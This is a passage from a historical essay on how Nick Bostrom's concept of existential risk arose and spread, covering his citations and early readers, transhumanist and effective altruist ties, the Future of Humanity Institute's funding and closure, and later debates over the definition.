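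The same record lists the article as peer reviewed, and Bostrom thanks several anonymous referees. Referees for a transhumanist journal were probably less inclined than other referees to question his view that failing to become posthuman would be a disaster, but they may have been better able to check what he wrote about nanotechnology.

His choice of journal fits his complaint in the interview that most work on transhumanism had taken place outside universities. He said the field needed to become "a legitimate area of academic research". He also urged readers to support the World Transhumanist Association and the Foresight Institute. In 2001, then, he saw the study of these dangers as part of the same project as the study of human enhancement, though later researchers did not have to share that view.

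### Nineteen names

Bostrom thanks 13 people for comments and six for discussions. He gives no affiliations, so some of them are hard to identify.

Several of the commenters worked on nanotechnology or AI. Freitas had calculated how fast runaway replicators could consume the biosphere. Gubrud had argued at a Foresight conference that nanotechnology would make arms races less stable than nuclear weapons had. Brian Atkins worked at the Singularity Institute, Amara Angelica edited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website, and Mike Treder later co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology.

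Three others were academics with an interest in probability or cosmology: John Leslie; the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who had written a paper with Bostrom; and the physicist Ken Olum, who used the self-indication assumption to argue against the doomsday argument. The economist Robin Hanson had published in both the Extropians' magazine and academic journals. The remaining four were Curt Adams, Douglas Chamberlain, Barbara Lamar and Robert Pisani.

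Bostrom thanks six people for discussions: Joy, Michaela Fistioc, John Oh, Pat Parker, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, and Keith DeRose, a philosopher at Yale, where Bostrom was teaching. Joy had called for giving up some new technologies, so he was not a natural ally of the transhumanists.

Bostrom's acknowledgements leave out Drexler, Max More and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent people in these circles, although he cites Drexler and Yudkowsky. The acknowledgements also include one of the circles' best-known critics, which makes them hard to read as a list of allies.

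### What the paper cites

Sorting Bostrom's 104 references by origin takes some judgement, but they divide roughly as follows.

| Origin | References |
|---|---|
| Transhumanist, nanotechnology and futurist circles | 31 |
| Academic philosophy | 18 |
| Natural science | 16 |
| Psychology and risk perception | 15 |
| Economics and policy | 15 |
| Fiction, journalism and other | 9 |

The transhumanist and nanotechnology group is the largest, at 30% of the total. It would still be the largest even if Hanson's three working papers on space colonisation and the Great Filter were counted as economics or natural science instead.

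Fifteen of the references are to Bostrom's own work, including nine of the 18 in philosophy. Most of the other nine concern side issues. For instance, he cites David Lewis on objective probability and John Rawls for a different meaning of "maximin". Leslie is the only other philosopher he cites for sustained work on human extinction. Bostrom was an academic philosopher, but he found little in the field to build on, or did not look very hard, since he left out Parfit.

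The older literature on nuclear war is almost entirely missing too. Bostrom cites nothing by Russell, Schell or Sagan, and on the strategy and politics of nuclear weapons he writes that he has "nothing to add". Nor does he cite Asimov's survey of catastrophes. The paper shows hardly any influence from the people who tried to prevent nuclear war, though Beard and Bronson's history may be right to treat them as the founders of the subject.

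Such counts don't show why Bostrom cites each work. He uses most of the transhumanist works to describe possible technologies and how they might go wrong, and he cites nobody for his definition of existential risk. He does cite *The Transhumanist FAQ* (1999), of which he was the first-named author, for "posthumanity".

### The first readers

In February 2002, subscribers to the Extropians' list were discussing *Top 10 ways the world will end*. Hal Finney, a computer scientist, argued that asteroids and magnetic field reversals were unlikely to threaten the whole human race within a few centuries, because the geological record shows that such disasters are rare. He was more worried about epidemics, ecological collapse, biotechnology, nanotechnology and runaway AI. Bostrom also argued that new technologies are more dangerous than natural hazards, but Finney may not have taken the idea from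 him. Finney mentioned "Bill Joy's unholy trinity" and did not mention Bostrom.

Atkins replied on 25 February, four days before the paper's official publication date. He recommended Bostrom's paper as "one of the more definitive works in this area" and sent readers to Bostrom's website. Atkins was one of the 13 people who had commented on the paper, so he was not an independent judge of it.

A month later Bradbury told the list that plenty of threats involved no technology, such as unknown asteroids, volcanoes and a great earthquake in the Pacific Northwest. Yudkowsky answered on 28 March with Bostrom's term. He wrote that by "threats" he meant existential risks or things that affect them, and that anything less should go by "its proper name, 'inconvenience'". The joke depends on the distinction between endurable and terminal risks, since the earthquake would be a catastrophe for Seattle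 but humanity would recover. He did not define the term or credit anyone for it, so he must have expected other subscribers to know it.

Bradbury replied the same day that he would rather separate natural hazards from man-made ones than adopt Bostrom's distinction. He pointed out that people tolerate a certain number of deaths each year from tobacco, cars and plane crashes without much effect on the pace of development. Ten months after the first announcement, the term was familiar on the list, but not everyone found it useful.

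Yudkowsky also ran SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and its consequences. No SL4 message from 2001 to 2004 has yet been confirmed to contain the term, though the list is an obvious place to look for its next uses. The earliest known use there is from June 2006, when Bill Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky about two draft chapters for Bostrom's forthcoming book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with a subject line that included "AI and existential risk". Hibbard sent the reply to SL4 and three other lists, so a count of the term across such lists could easily include the same message four times.

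### Missing records

The public archives preserve email much better than conversation. The Foresight Institute's *1999 Foresight Gathering* (1999) was off the record, and the institute kept the full conference site behind a password. The institute again asked for "no media writeups" in *Foresight Vision Weekend* (2003). If it also did so in 2001, participants would have had little reason to publish an account of Bostrom's session. There is no known recording or transcript, so we can't tell whether he used "existential risk" aloud that weekend or whether somebody in the audience suggested a change.

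The Berlin organisers directed people to a separate discussion list on Yahoo Groups, whose archives Yahoo later deleted. The 13 commenters presumably sent many of their remarks privately, and the referees' reports are not public. Any of these could have contained the suggestion to mention nuclear war in the abstract or to write "Earth-originating intelligent life".

The most useful missing document is the draft Bostrom put online in May 2001. The copy now on his website is the published version, so historians can compare the abstracts but not the full texts. If a web archive saved the draft, they could check whether it already contained the definition, the grid and maxipok, and how much of the argument for pre-emptive force he had written before September 11.

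## How the idea relates to transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism

Only two of the organisations that people usually associate with existential risk existed when Bostrom began using the term in 2001. He and the British philosopher David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Bostrom's institute at Oxford opened in 2005, effective altruists began to organise around 2009, and a second university centre opened at Cambridge in 2012.

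The transhumanist, rationalist and effective altruist movements shared people, money and beliefs, though rarely all three at once. A researcher can take a foundation's money without sharing its aims, and colleagues can disagree about human enhancement.

### What transhumanists wrote about danger before 2001

On 27 March 1998 Bostrom sent other transhumanists a draft statement of what they stood for, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (1998). The fifth of its seven principles describes two tragedies. In one, the benefits of technology never arrive because of "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions". In the other, intelligent life goes extinct "because of some disaster or war involving advanced technologies". Four years later Bostrom classed both as existential risks. He counted a permanent halt to progress among the "crunches" and a sudden technological disaster among the "bangs".

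Bostrom may not have written the sentence about extinction himself. Max More, Sandberg and Pearce were among those who had commented on the draft, and the association, now called Humanity+, credits 22 people with the finished statement, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues. But Bostrom certainly knew the idea three years before he announced his paper.

The current text of the Declaration is poor evidence of what transhumanists believed in 1998, because several authors have revised it since, and the board of Humanity+ adopted a version in 2009. A copy on the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Transhumanist Declaration on Human Potential* page warns of "the loss of most, or even all, of what we hold valuable", and adds that some of the ways this could happen are subtle. This wording is closer to Bostrom's 2002 definition than to the 1998 draft, so transhumanists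 probably borrowed the point from the study of existential risk, rather than the other way round.

Bostrom changed his one-sentence definition of transhumanism when he announced the *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998) on 8 April. He had previously said that people "can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". The new definition began with the prediction that technology would dramatically transform the human condition. He still thought it good to overcome biological limits by "rational methods", but the new wording left room for changes that nobody wants.

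In *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), Bostrom lists ten possibilities that readers would soon hear discussed. "Extinction of intelligent life" is seventh, between much longer lifespans and the internet. He writes that the risks are "as enormous as the potential benefits", and that terrorists might obtain nanotechnology before anyone had built a defence, which might not even be possible if attackers have a built-in advantage. The misuse of nanotechnology still topped his list of "bangs" in 2002, for much the same reason. The copy on his website was lightly revised in 2001, but the same passage appears in *what is transhumanism* (2013), an anonymous repost that seems to reproduce the original text.

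Bostrom added a postscript in September 2001, four months after he put the draft of his paper online. He explained that his aim in 1998 had been to make people aware of what might happen, and that he now wanted to take more account of the "obstacles and downsides". He called planning to minimise the risks of destructive technology "a central concern". He also worried about a utopia in which "we have forgotten to include the things we care about most", the kind of loss he called a whimper.

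Other transhumanists did not always think of danger first. When Bostrom was collecting questions for the association's FAQ in July 1998, he added one about dangers at Michael Nielsen's suggestion (*FAQ*, 1998). Announcing the finished version in *The FAQ is completed!* (1999), he said that some objections to transhumanism pointed to genuine problems, which he had not tried to play down. A stronger statement, that working to prevent disasters is "an essential part of the transhumanist agenda", is often quoted, but it comes from the 2003 edition of *The Transhumanist FAQ*, a year after the founding paper, so it can't show what transhumanists thought before then.

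Bostrom worked with other transhumanists and shared much of their doctrine, including the hope of becoming posthuman and the list of technologies to worry about. It is harder to say who influenced whom, because he helped write the movement's main documents. He gave danger more weight than many of his colleagues did, and at least one sympathiser, the sociologist Steve Fuller, thought he gave it too much. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Fuller called Bostrom's conception of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" and objected that Bostrom treats risk as a threat.

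### The Singularity Institute and the rationalists

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran a session at the Foresight Institute's gathering in April 2001. Beard and Torres date Yudkowsky's institute to 2005, which is too late.

The institute first aimed to bring about superintelligence, which it presented to donors as a charitable cause. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes an appeal from 2002: "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Another appeal from that year described smarter-than-human AI as a direct solution to cancer, AIDS, world hunger and poverty. The institute's staff later stopped trying to build such a system and worked on how to make one safe.

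The change was less abrupt than it sounds. By March 2002 Bostrom had cited Yudkowsky on the dangers of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky had adopted Bostrom's term. That same year, Yudkowsky's institute was asking for money to build superintelligence while he was warning that technology could end human history. He called the intended result "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that would be safe because its makers had given it good goals. Someone who believes others will soon build a dangerous version can want both speed and safety without contradiction, although the two aims compete for time and money.

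The institute's staff and the transhumanists overlapped. For example, a list of credits reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation names Yudkowsky as a contributor to the transhumanist FAQ. No known record shows that the institute paid for Bostrom's work.

The rationalist community took shape later, partly with help from Oxford. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Bostrom's institute started a group blog called Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Beard and Torres name Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson as the blog's founders, which is consistent with Sandberg's account because Hanson was a research associate of the institute. The blog later became Hanson's personal blog, and LessWrong grew out of it. The rationalist community is therefore partly an offshoot of existential risk research and cannot be its source.

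Some of rationalism's interests appear in earlier transhumanist writing. In a 1998 essay, Bostrom wrote that an important transhumanist goal was to improve society "as an epistemic community", meaning to make it better at finding out what is true. He recommended Hanson's proposal for markets in which people could bet on disputed scientific claims, so that anyone could see what informed people thought was likely. Rationalists share this enthusiasm for forecasting and for correcting their own biases. But someone who wants to reason better may have no view about human extinction, and not all transhumanists who want longer lives care about betting markets.

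### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom published the concept of existential risk three years before the Future of Humanity Institute opened. Asterisk magazine nevertheless introduces Tom Ough's article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* by calling the institute the research centre "that brought us the concept of existential risk".

James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had become a writer on the future, funded Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom had heard from Julian Savulescu, a philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for a few researchers at the institute for three years. Sandberg says Martin saw the twenty-first century as a "make or break century", a view that suited Bostrom's concerns and did not require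 believing in transhumanism.

The early staff did have transhumanist ties. Sandberg, one of the first people Bostrom hired, had been a fellow member of the Extropians. The two men lodged in the house of Derek Parfit, who made the best-known argument about why extinction would be bad. Sandberg moved in only in 2006, so the shared house can't explain Bostrom's 2002 paper, which doesn't cite Parfit. It might help explain why Bostrom cited Parfit at length in 2013.

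The institute's first website also used transhumanist language. In October 2005 the institute announced there that researchers would study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". Bostrom had used the phrase "transform the human condition" in his earlier definition of transhumanism. The institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics and social effects of enhancement, and the Oxford researchers studied ways to improve thinking and memory.

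The European Union funded that project, and Sandberg recalls that money was so tight in those years that staff sometimes had to research less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". The early programme therefore doesn't fully reflect what they cared about most, though Bostrom and Sandberg had both been interested in enhancement for years. Work on global catastrophes grew alongside the enhancement research. In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophes, where Yudkowsky spoke, and Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. By 2010 the work on enhancement was winding down.

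Sandberg gives these figures for the institute's funding:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through his Oxford school | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| The same school's technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
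| European Research Council | Not stated | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Sandberg says that up to 2016 the Martin School supplied 60% of the money, Amlin 20% and private donors 20%. These figures evidently exclude the European Union's project and the 2015 grants. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were risking a shared failure by all relying on the same few catastrophe models, and was not paying for work on extinction. Neither the World Transhumanist Association nor the Singularity Institute appears among the funders.

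Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, did not fund the Future of Humanity Institute until 2017, twelve years after it opened. Its two grants totaled £14.9 million, more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given before. Much of the larger grant remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, stopped it from hiring.

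The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who had worked there almost from the start, blames bureaucracy but admits that he and his colleagues neglected their relations with the university. Ough quotes a former staff member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university has given only a vague public explanation. Neither account shows that Oxford closed the institute because it rejected the idea of existential risk.

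### Cambridge

The founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had different backgrounds. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, had published a book on the dangers of the 21st century in 2003. Huw Price was the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. Jaan Tallinn had helped create Skype and later became an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

None of them came to the subject through the Extropians or the World Transhumanist Association, but the centre did have ties to Oxford. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Oxford institute's administrator, became the centre's founding executive director, and Tallinn occasionally visited the Oxford office. Sandberg calls the two centres "sibling institutes".

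The difference shows most clearly in research that doesn't depend on any view about posthumans. In 2018 a group at Cambridge that included a cosmologist, two biologists interested in conservation and ecology, a geneticist and a specialist in disaster law published a new way of classifying global catastrophes. For each danger, they asked which vital system would fail, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people had failed to stop it. For instance, a volcanic eruption might damage the food supply by putting dust in the upper atmosphere, and then kill far more people if governments had no plans to share food.

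### Effective altruism

The term "existential risk" is about eight years older than effective altruism, though people sometimes credit effective altruists with inventing it. The movement's first concern was global poverty, and by the time it took up existential risk, an institute was already studying the subject.

Toby Ord, one of the founders of effective altruism, is a philosopher who trained as a computer scientist. He decided to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance, partly under the influence of Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who had argued that we have as much duty to help someone dying 10,000 miles away as to rescue someone drowning in front of us. When other people asked about doing the same, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. He also compared health programmes in poor countries and found that some did so much more good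 per pound than others that a careless choice could waste 99% of the possible benefit.

Effective altruist reasoning can lead to a concern with existential risk. Effective altruists try to help as many people as possible, wherever they live. If it makes no difference when people live either, and most people who will ever exist have not yet been born, then protecting the future may help the greatest number. Effective altruists also compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. Hardly anybody was working to prevent human extinction, so an extra researcher or donation might achieve a lot. The argument is weakest on tractability, because nobody can observe an extinction that didn't happen the way a charity can count the mosquito nets it has handed out.

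Many effective altruists did not take every step. Some kept working on poverty, and others turned to farm animals. The movement has never required its members to favour human enhancement. Beard and Torres say the movement had no prior commitment to transhumanist values, though they think most members are utilitarians or sympathetic to utilitarianism. Its founders seriously considered the name "Effective Utilitarian Community".

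People in these movements had close ties long before their ideas grew close. Ord and Bostrom wrote a paper together in 2006 on status quo bias, using the question of whether to raise human intelligence as their test case, and Ord later became a senior researcher at Bostrom's institute. The Centre for Effective Altruism shared an office with the institute, and the two ran the Global Priorities Project together. In 2021 Bostrom's staff and several non-profit organisations moved to Trajan House, where a shared lunch room was meant to get people from different groups talking.

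According to Sandberg, effective altruists took the idea of existential risk from the institute, and the institute's staff learned from them to choose topics by asking where their work would make the greatest difference. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) brought existential risk and effective altruism together for a wide audience. Effective altruists arguably made existential risk much better known and far better funded.

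### Three waves

Beard and Torres arrange this history into three "waves", each with its own values and methods.

| Wave | Begins | Values | Typical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2002 | Transhumanism and total utilitarianism | Trace each disaster to one main cause |
| Second | About 2009 | Effective altruism and longtermism | Estimate probabilities and compare expected value |
| Third | Mid-2010s | No single ethical view | Study weaknesses in connected systems |

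A first-wave researcher might ask how likely an engineered virus is and how to stop anyone from making it. A second-wave researcher would ask whether a million pounds would do more good if spent on preventing such a virus or on AI safety. Third-wave researchers would also look at crowded hospitals, fragile food supplies and distrust of governments, any of which might turn a manageable outbreak into a collapse.

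The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, one of the third wave's sources, contrasts "sexy" risks with "unsexy" ones. Sexy risks, such as a hostile superintelligence, strike suddenly and fit neatly into one discipline. Unsexy risks, such as soil erosion or the loss of fresh water, build up slowly, and no discipline is clearly responsible for studying them. She thinks the field has focused too much on sexy risks.

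The same people appear in the records of all three waves, and Beard and Torres do not claim that the waves were separate groups or that each replaced the last. They place Bostrom's 2002 paper in the first wave, use his expected-value calculations to illustrate the second, and discuss his 2019 classification of civilisation's vulnerabilities under the third. Sandberg, a former Extropian, co-wrote one of their third-wave examples.

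The funding only partly fits the account of a second wave, in which effective altruists' way of comparing causes led many of them to put AI safety first. At Oxford, effective altruists enlarged a programme of AI work that was already under way. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence* (2014). The Future of Humanity Institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired its first technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, years before Open Philanthropy's first grant.

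The third wave also revived an older approach. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*, based on a computer model of how population, industry, pollution and natural resources affect one another. Beard and Torres describe that report in their section on the field's prehistory. The waves therefore show roughly when each approach became prominent among people who used the term "existential risk", but not when anyone first thought of it. Rationalists also have no wave of their own, since Yudkowsky appears in the first and his blog in the second.

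Beard and Torres were also taking part in the debate they describe. Their account places Torres in the third wave, as the first scholar to propose studying "agential risk", the danger from people who would destroy the world if they could. Beard and Torres write that most people would find the first wave's goals absurd. A historian more sympathetic to transhumanism might have drawn the boundaries between the waves differently.

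### Is effective altruism a Trojan horse?

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that effective altruism is "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her view, its leaders used the respectable cause of fighting global poverty to bring in a transhumanist programme that the public would otherwise have rejected. She calls longtermism "nothing more than a skillful rebranding" of that programme.

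Gleiberman's best evidence of a strategy is a 2002 paper by James Hughes, a leading member of the World Transhumanist Association. Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and available to all. He thought this would win them public support. She believes transhumanists followed his advice by presenting their technologies as a means of saving lives and themselves as the people who would prevent disaster.

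Transhumanists argued like effective altruists before effective altruism existed. The Singularity Institute's appeals to donors are one example. Gleiberman quotes another from Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned for research to cure ageing. In 2006 de Grey compared that research with feeding the starving, using healthy years of life as the measure, and concluded that curing ageing should get most of the effort. Transhumanists also knew that poverty was a problem for their case, since the 2003 FAQ includes the question of whether it would be better to concentrate on "improving the situation of the poor" than to plan for the far future.

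She then points to Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which effective altruists often cite. Bostrom observed that with every second's delay in settling other galaxies, an enormous number of possible lives are lost, so a utilitarian might want technology to advance as fast as possible. But he argued that far more would be lost by never settling them than by settling them late, so a utilitarian should put safety first. Gleiberman thinks this warning about safety serves the old transhumanist goal. She finds the same pattern in the work of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in 2018 that never building human-level AI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it.

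Gleiberman also lists Open Philanthropy grants of $8.3 million for research on rejuvenation through the dilution of blood, nearly $3 million to a laboratory that works on mapping the brain, and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Extending life and copying minds are long-standing transhumanist aims. But she offers these grants as examples and doesn't say what share of the foundation's spending they represent. A donor could also fund research on ageing only to reduce illness in old age.

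The dates count against the idea that concern about safety was a disguise. Bostrom was writing about extinction in March 1998, four years before Hughes gave his advice, and his readers were other transhumanists, who did not need to be won over. His 2001 talk in Berlin was also for transhumanists. Gleiberman could reply, correctly, that by the late 1990s Bostrom already wanted academics to take transhumanism seriously, but that doesn't explain why he would feign concern about safety to people who already agreed with him.

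Concern for future people does not come only from transhumanists. Sidgwick and Parfit had argued for it, and in a footnote Gleiberman herself cites the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who in 1973 called it "temporally parochial" to deny future generations equal value. Effective altruists could have reached longtermism from these writers without reading about posthumans. In practice, they also had Bostrom's papers, and some worked near him.

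Her account of their aims also needs some qualification, because someone can believe that humanity should eventually build superintelligence and still want to stop anyone from building it now. Soares and Yudkowsky took that position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt. Gleiberman counts enthusiasm for a technology and alarm about it as two ways of promoting the same thing, which makes such cases hard to assess. It would help to know what she would count as a sincere attempt to prevent a disaster.

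The image of the Trojan horse also implies that the leaders hid their real aim, but Gleiberman's evidence for what they believe comes largely from their own public websites, forums and books. She is more persuasive when she argues that newcomers heard mostly about malaria and cheap medical treatment, and heard about AI and the far future once they were more involved. Somebody who gave money because of the first message might reasonably feel misled by the second. But an organisation can advertise its most popular cause without having invented it as bait, and Ord had promised most of his future income to the poverty work. Gleiberman doesn't quote a letter or plan in which the founders said this work was a cover from the beginning, and she would need one to show that it was.

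## How the definition changed and the term spread

In 2002, Bostrom defined three of his four classes of existential disaster in terms of posthumanity. He then revised his wording twice and published a calculation of how many lives the future might hold. In 2020, Toby Ord defined the whole category without mentioning posthumanity. Many readers now use "existential risk" to mean only human extinction.

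### From posthumanity to potential

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) put a number on what humanity might lose, without redefining existential risk. Cremer and Kemp report his argument that if our descendants settled our supercluster of galaxies and turned its matter into computers, about 10³⁸ simulated people could live there every century. That is a million billion times his figure of 10²³ for biological humans, so simulated people account for nearly all the potential in this calculation.

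The total depends on several assumptions. Simulated minds must be conscious, or the number falls back to 10²³. Their lives must be happy on balance, and no other civilisation can have taken the galaxies first. It must also be a loss when a happy person never comes to exist. People who share Narveson's view would deny this last assumption.

A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second's delay in settling the supercluster would mean roughly 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom still put safety before speed because, if a settled supercluster would last a billion years, a 1% risk of never settling it would mean losing as many lives, on average, as a delay of ten million years.

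Later writers changed what *astronomical waste* refers to. Bostrom's subtitle refers to delay, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, authors who use it usually mean the cost of never expanding into space, or of doing so badly.

In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which he edited with Ćirković, Bostrom changed his grid of risks. Torres explains that Bostrom added a level of scope, "transgenerational", for harms that affect "all generations that could come to exist", and moved existential risks there. He made the change because ageing was an awkward case for the old grid. The new grid doesn't fully solve the problem, since ageing will also kill later generations unless somebody cures it.

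In a 2008 book, Bostrom also described a terminal harm as one that causes death or permanently and drastically reduces "quality of life", without mentioning posthumanity. The same book contains the most widely cited definition of a global catastrophic risk, though Jehn and colleagues think it may also be the vaguest.

Bostrom's 2013 definition covers the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its "potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes an ending in the very distant future, after civilisation has used up everything within its reach. Bostrom had said in 2002 that such an ending might be the best we can hope for, but his definition at the time made no exception for it.

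In the classes of disaster, Bostrom replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of "economic productivity and control over nature". This describes what a society can do rather than what its members are like, so people with ordinary bodies and very advanced machines might qualify. Bostrom was still interested in posthumans, though. In a remark quoted by Cremer and Kemp, he wrote in the same paper that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe", whereas in 2002 it had been a crunch by definition.

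Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020) is the shortest. An existential risk is one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", whether through extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, or a permanent dystopia. He defines our potential as all the futures open to us, and does not say which is best. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level, which he calls "existential security". People could then spend a long time deciding together what to do with the future, a period he calls the "Long Reflection".

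| Text | What humanity could lose | Place of posthumanity |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Intelligent life from Earth, or most of its potential | Defines three of the four classes |
| "Astronomical Waste", 2003 | Up to 10³⁸ possible lives a century | Simulated minds make up nearly the whole total |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008 | The lives of all future generations, or their quality of life | Absent from the grid |
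| Bostrom, 2013 | Intelligent life from Earth, or its potential for desirable development | Gives way to technological maturity in the classes |
| Ord, 2020 | Humanity's long-term potential | Absent from the definition |

### Three test cases

The definitions differ on cases where humanity survives or where something better replaces it. In the table, "yes" means the outcome is an existential catastrophe. "Astronomical Waste" has no definition of its own, so its row gives the size of the loss.

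| Text | Permanent stagnation in comfort | Replacement by posthuman successors | Collapse, with recovery after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Yes, a crunch | No, unless they achieve very little of what is possible | No |
| "Astronomical Waste", 2003 | Almost total loss | No loss if they flourish | Tiny fraction of the total |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008 | Depends on what we compare their quality of life with | Unclear, since the grid gives human extinction as its example | No |
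| Bostrom, 2013 | Yes | No, unless their future is badly flawed | No, unless civilisation keeps collapsing |
| Ord, 2020 | Yes, if nobody can ever end it | No, if they count as "humanity" | No |

In 2002, Bostrom illustrated comfortable stagnation with Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a world government keeps people contented and prevents change. Few readers would want to live there, so the example is easier to judge than a pleasant, free society that never advances.

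"Astronomical Waste" implies that even that society would be a disaster. Cremer and Kemp cite Jason Matheny's low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live if humanity never leaves the Earth. Bostrom's supercluster would hold 10²² times as many in a single century. By this standard, the whole future of a happy Earth is hardly better than extinction, and anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the standard.

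Ord's wording, unlike the arithmetic, distinguishes leaving potential unused from losing it. If people stop developing new technology because they like their lives as they are, they still have their potential as long as they could start again whenever they wished, even if they never do. They have lost it if a government has made starting again impossible.

In the third case, a collapse that lasts 10,000 years would mean the loss of 10⁴⁰ lives at Bostrom's rate of 10³⁸ a century. That is only one part in 100,000 of the lives possible in a billion-year future. Bostrom had already said in 2002 that a worldwide dark age would be endurable if it eventually ended.

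Torres objects that the word "permanent" is too strict. If civilisation lay in ruins for a billion years and then recovered, the disaster would not count as existential, although it would have lasted about as long as Parfit thought the Earth would remain habitable. Another definition that Cremer and Kemp discuss, "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", avoids this problem because a loss can be very large without being permanent. Greaves prefers expected value for a different reason, based on the case of the tyranny that has a 1% chance of falling.

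But expected value gives a strange result in the 10,000-year case. Suppose that when the collapse happens, humanity has an even chance of ever recovering. About half of the future's expected value disappears that day, so an existential catastrophe has happened. If humanity then recovers and achieves everything it could have achieved without the collapse, historians will have to say that it survived an existential catastrophe with its potential intact. Under Bostrom's definition, they would say it had faced an existential risk and been lucky.

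### Good extinction and bad extinction

Torres's main objections concern the second case, replacement. The first example is a species that evolves from us by natural selection over millions of years and is wiser, healthier and kinder than we are. Torres calls it *Gedanken experimentus*, after the German for "thought experiment". *Homo sapiens* is gone by the time it appears, so anyone who defines existential risk as human extinction has to call this a catastrophe, even though it seems good. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction. Bostrom's definition avoids the problem, because intelligent life from Earth is doing better than ever.

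The second example is a problem for Bostrom's definition. Somebody copies the mind of a religious extremist onto a computer. The copy makes more copies, which think much faster than people do and improve themselves until they are vastly more intelligent. They keep the extremist's beliefs, kill every human being, spread through space and live happily from then on. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and flourished, so by that definition no existential catastrophe seems to have happened. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction, and points out that Bostrom himself regards the destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines as an existential risk.

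Bostrom could reply, based on his 2013 wording, that a future beginning with the murder of eight billion people may not be "desirable". But whether something is an existential catastrophe would then depend on how an outcome came about as well as how good it is, and researchers would need a moral theory to decide how much the murders matter.

Torres tentatively proposes defining the victims as our current population "or any future population that we care about". This gives the expected answer in both examples, because we would be glad to become *Gedanken experimentus* and would hate to be killed by the extremist's copies. It also makes the definition depend on who "we" are, since the extremist's followers might care about the copies.

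It is also unclear how to measure potential. A transhumanist might measure it by technological progress, but Torres notes that an anarcho-primitivist, who thinks people were better off as hunter-gatherers, could say that we will fulfil our potential by giving up farming. No observation could settle which of them is right. According to Jehn and colleagues, Torres compared five definitions of existential risk in 2023 and argued for using different ones in different contexts.

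### The "techno-utopian" framework

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a broader attack in 2021, in the first version of *Democratising Risk*. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the centre in Cambridge. They call the field's original framework the "techno-utopian approach". They present it as an "ideal type", a simplified pattern that actual authors match more or less closely, so one author's rejection of one part doesn't refute their account.

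Ord's more neutral wording doesn't satisfy them. They point out that he treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but doesn't explain why farming should bring people closer to their potential. They also note that his last chapter focuses on settling space and going beyond present human limits. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because readers can see his transhumanist values and argue with them, while an abstract word like "potential" may hide an author's values even from the author.

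They also argue that Ord's plan is circular. Humanity is supposed to remove the threats to its potential before working out what that potential is, but people can't recognise every threat until they know what the potential is. For example, someone who hopes to overcome human biology will see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone else will see faster progress as one.

Cremer and Kemp admit that the circularity is harmless in some cases. An asteroid strike would eliminate so many good futures that people with very different values can agree to prevent it. The circularity becomes a problem when protecting one good future means giving up another, a choice Ord can't postpone until the Long Reflection.

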